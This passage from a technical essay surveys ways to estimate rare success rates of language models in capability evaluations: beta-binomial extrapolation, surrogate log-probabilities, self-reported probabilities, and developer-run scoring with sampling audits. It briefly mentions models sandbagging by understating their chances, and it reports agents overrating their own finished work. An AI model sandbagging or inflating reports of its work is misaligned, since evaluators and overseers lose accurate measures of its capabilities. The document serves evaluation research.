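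The tests used programming problems, competition mathematics and harmful requests, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. In the main comparison, each method used 10,000 samples, about 50 to 100 per problem, to forecast pass@k for up to 1,000 attempts. The beta-binomial forecasts were closest to the recorded results, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. This is good evidence for forecasts about one order of magnitude beyond the data. Kazdan and colleagues could not check success rates below 10^-4, and they acknowledge that if the true rates do not follow a beta distribution, even unlimited sampling would not correct the forecast. The method also assumes independent attempts, so it does not cover an attacker who learns from each failure.

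### What the samples leave open

A good fit does not guarantee a good forecast. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that n samples per problem generally determine pass@k only for k up to n, even with an unlimited number of problems. In the simplest case, evaluators take one sample per problem and half of the samples are correct. Every problem might have a 50% success rate, which would make pass@10 99.9%. Or half the problems might always be solved and the rest never, which would make pass@10 50%. A second sample per problem would distinguish these two cases, but adding more problems of the same kind would not.

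They measured the ambiguity on recorded sets of 10,000 attempts per problem. The table shows the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

| Test and model | Recorded attempts | Range compatible with 16 samples per problem | Beta-binomial forecast from 64 samples per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 8.7% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 4.3% |
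| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.001% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71% | 50% to 78% | 72% |

With 64 samples per problem, the compatible ranges become very narrow. But all these ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, so a real test with about a hundred leaves more uncertainty.

The beta-binomial forecast was roughly right in three cases and about 200 times too low on GSM8K. One GSM8K problem had a success rate of 0.13% and all the others were above 20%, and a smooth curve fits that pattern badly. Singh and Singh gave every problem the same number of samples, whereas the complete method of Kazdan and colleagues allocates samples adaptively and would have concentrated them on the hard problem. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the fitted curve than against the complete method.

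The close match on CodeContests partly depends on the success rates assumed for the 87 of 140 problems that the model never solved in 10,000 attempts. If those rates are zero, 71% of the 140 problems remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. If each of the 87 has a small chance of success, the figure is about 68%.

When every attempt at every problem fails, the data no longer constrain the forecast from below. The beta-binomial fit is best when the success rate is zero, so it predicts no success however many attempts the model gets. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing a starting distribution for the success rate and updating it with the data, but then the choice largely determines the answer. Suppose a model has failed a task 1,000 times:

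| Starting distribution | Estimated success rate | Chance of a success in the next 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Beta with α = 1, β = 1 | 10^-3 | 91% |
| Beta with α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 5 × 10^-4 | 70% |
| Beta with α = 0.01, β = 1 | 10^-5 | 2.4% |

All three use the same thousand failures. For a task with a short answer, a single forced score could show which of the three is closest.

### Reading another model's log-probabilities

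An evaluator who cannot see a closed model's log-probabilities can still run an open-weight model and read its log-probabilities instead. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, tested this on agents that call software tools or write code. The open model, or surrogate, reads the same context as the agent, together with the action the agent proposes. It then scores the action in one of several ways:

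- the probability of "yes" when asked whether the action is correct
- the log-probability of the values the agent filled in, such as a date or an account number
- the same log-probability minus its value when the user's request is hidden, which resembles the mutual-information score
- a comparison of the tool the agent chose with similar tools

On 139 solutions to hard programming problems, the surrogate's "yes" probability separated correct actions from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's own stated confidence. The surrogate in this test was a large open model. With smaller surrogates, the advantage was often slight. Across five other sets of tasks, the average gain over the agent's stated confidence was 0.022.

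Zhao and colleagues asked one Qwen model to state its confidence from 0 to 100, then read the probability of its verdict instead. Using the probability raised the AUC by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six sets of tasks.

The surrogate can also predict correctness better than agreement between an agent's repeated samples. Two of the agents made identical calls in 94% to 96% of repeated samples, so agreement was a weak sign of correctness. The AUC was 0.57 to 0.62 for agreement and 0.72 to 0.77 for the surrogate. For agents whose answers varied more, agreement worked about as well as the surrogate.

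However, none of these scores estimates the closed model's success rate. Suppose one closed model writes a working exploit once in a thousand attempts and another once in a billion. A surrogate model assigns the reference exploit the same probability in both cases, because the calculation uses no information about either closed model.

A surrogate could help by grading sampled attempts that no program can check, but it would have to accept very few wrong ones. If the success rate is 10^-4 and the surrogate accepts 1% of wrong attempts, it accepts about a hundred wrong attempts for every correct one. A higher log-probability can also indicate a mistake when the most fluent action is the wrong one, so Zhao and colleagues had to use examples with known answers to determine whether a higher score indicated success or a mistake on each kind of task.

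### Asking the model for its probabilities

The easiest substitute is to ask the model how likely it is to produce a given answer. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared the answers to such questions with direct measurements. A direct test might compare the probabilities the model assigns to "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". An indirect test quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to come next. A model with perfect access to its own predictions would give the same probabilities in both tests.

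Hu and Levy tested six models, from small Flan-T5 models to GPT-3.5, on predicting words and judging sentences. The models' answers to questions often correlated with direct measurements of their probabilities, but the correlation weakened as the questions became less like plain word prediction. The direct measurements were usually at least as accurate as the answers. They concluded that a wrong answer is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

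Larger models answer these questions better, but their answers may not reflect their own probabilities. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. Most judged grammar accurately both when asked directly and when their probabilities were compared, but the two methods agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained with a different random seed. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) discusses one explanation, that models use different knowledge to judge sentences than to write them.

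Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Me, Myself, and π*. They measured how often models chose each side of an ethical dilemma over ten runs with reasoning, then asked for a prediction without reasoning. Across this and three other tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. But the other models were quite different, so the comparison does not rule out the explanation Song and colleagues tested, that similar models behave alike. Ten runs are also too few to measure a choice that a model makes once in a thousand runs.

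Models usually overestimate how likely they are to succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model overestimated its success rate on single-step tasks before trying them, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found agents that predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. In *AgentTime* (2026), the newer models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also overrated their finished programming work, by an average of 20 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50%.

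Errors of this size make stated probabilities useless for telling a rate of 10^-3 from one of 10^-6. The usual accuracy measures could hide this failure. *Blind Spots* (2026) sensibly averages five estimates per task from each model and compares the average with the model's success rate over repeated attempts. One of its two accuracy measures is the Brier score, here the average squared error. If a model states 1% when the true rate is one in a million, its estimate is 10,000 times too high, but the squared error is only about 0.0001.

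Giving the model the reference answer and asking whether it is correct does not solve the problem either. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five open models correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and the models' stated confidence barely separated the two. Even a reliable judgment would show only that the model recognizes the correct answer, not how often it would produce it. A model that sandbags could also understate its chances of success.

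### Having the developer run the scoring

The remaining option keeps forced scoring but moves it to the developer's computers. The evaluator sends prompts and candidate answers, and the developer returns the total log-probability of each answer. This takes little computing power. Zhao and colleagues scored an agent's action with a 14-billion-parameter model in 123 to 159 milliseconds on one graphics processor, so a thousand answers would take two or three minutes. A frontier model would need more hardware, but scoring would still take very little computation compared with sampling.

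The developer and evaluator first have to agree on the exact text that comes before each answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt. The average probability per token was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. For a three-token answer, that would mean total probabilities of 0.3% and 39%. Part of the gap exists because the models had chosen their answers under the second prompt, but a developer could still lower the scores considerably by choosing an unfavourable prompt. The evaluator should therefore specify the chat template, system prompt, end token and decoding settings.

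Returning only an answer's total log-probability protects the developer's design, but the evaluator cannot see which parts of the answer are improbable. For example, the evaluator cannot tell from the total whether refusal training has made the first words improbable. The evaluator can ask for two subtotals, one for the opening and one for the rest.

The developer's reported probabilities are harder to trust, because the developer benefits if dangerous abilities look weak. Evaluators can partly check them by sampling through the ordinary interface. If the developer reports a probability of 5%, the answer should appear about 50 times in 1,000 samples, give or take 7. A falsely low report is also easy to expose when the true probability is moderate. For example, if the developer reports 10^-7 for a short answer whose true probability is 10^-4, an evaluator who draws 30,000 samples has a 95%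 chance of seeing the answer at least once. Those samples cost $9 at the prices assumed above.

The evaluator doesn't need to check every score. If the developer has falsified a tenth of the scores in this way, checking 30 randomly chosen answers costs $270 and has a 95% chance of exposing at least one false score. The evaluator should choose the answers only after the scores arrive. This check also reveals whether the developer scored a different version of the model from the one it sells. It works only if the interface allows the same decoding settings, and it cannot expose a score that is too low when the true rate is 10^-8.

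Sending test questions to the developer also risks revealing them. The evaluator can hide which answer is correct by mixing it, unlabelled, with matched wrong answers, which are needed to interpret the score anyway. This helps little with factual questions, because the developer can look up the answers, but it helps more with unpublished problems that take experts days to solve. On hazardous subjects, the answers may be too dangerous to send without strict controls.

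Evaluators can detect leaks by holding back half of the questions. If a later model improves much more on the half that the developer saw than on the other half, the developer has probably trained on it, and the evaluator should discard that half.

The table compares these substitutes with plain sampling.

| Method | What it estimates | Lowest rate reached | Main bias or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
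| Plain sampling | Success rate under the provider's settings | About 3/n to detect, 25/n to measure within 20% | Gives zero for rarer successes |
| Beta-binomial extrapolation | Share of problems solved within k attempts | About 10^-4 in tests | Depends on the fitted curve, and predicts zero if every attempt fails |
| Another model's log-probabilities | Whether a proposed action is correct | None, because it does not measure a rate | Reflects the surrogate, and can favour fluent mistakes |
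| Stated probabilities | The model's opinion of its chances | No reliable results for rare successes | Usually far too high, but a sandbagging model could understate them |
| Scoring by the developer | Exact probability of each reference answer | No fixed limit, but sampling can cheaply check only rates of about 10^-4 or more | Misses other wordings, and depends on the developer's honesty |
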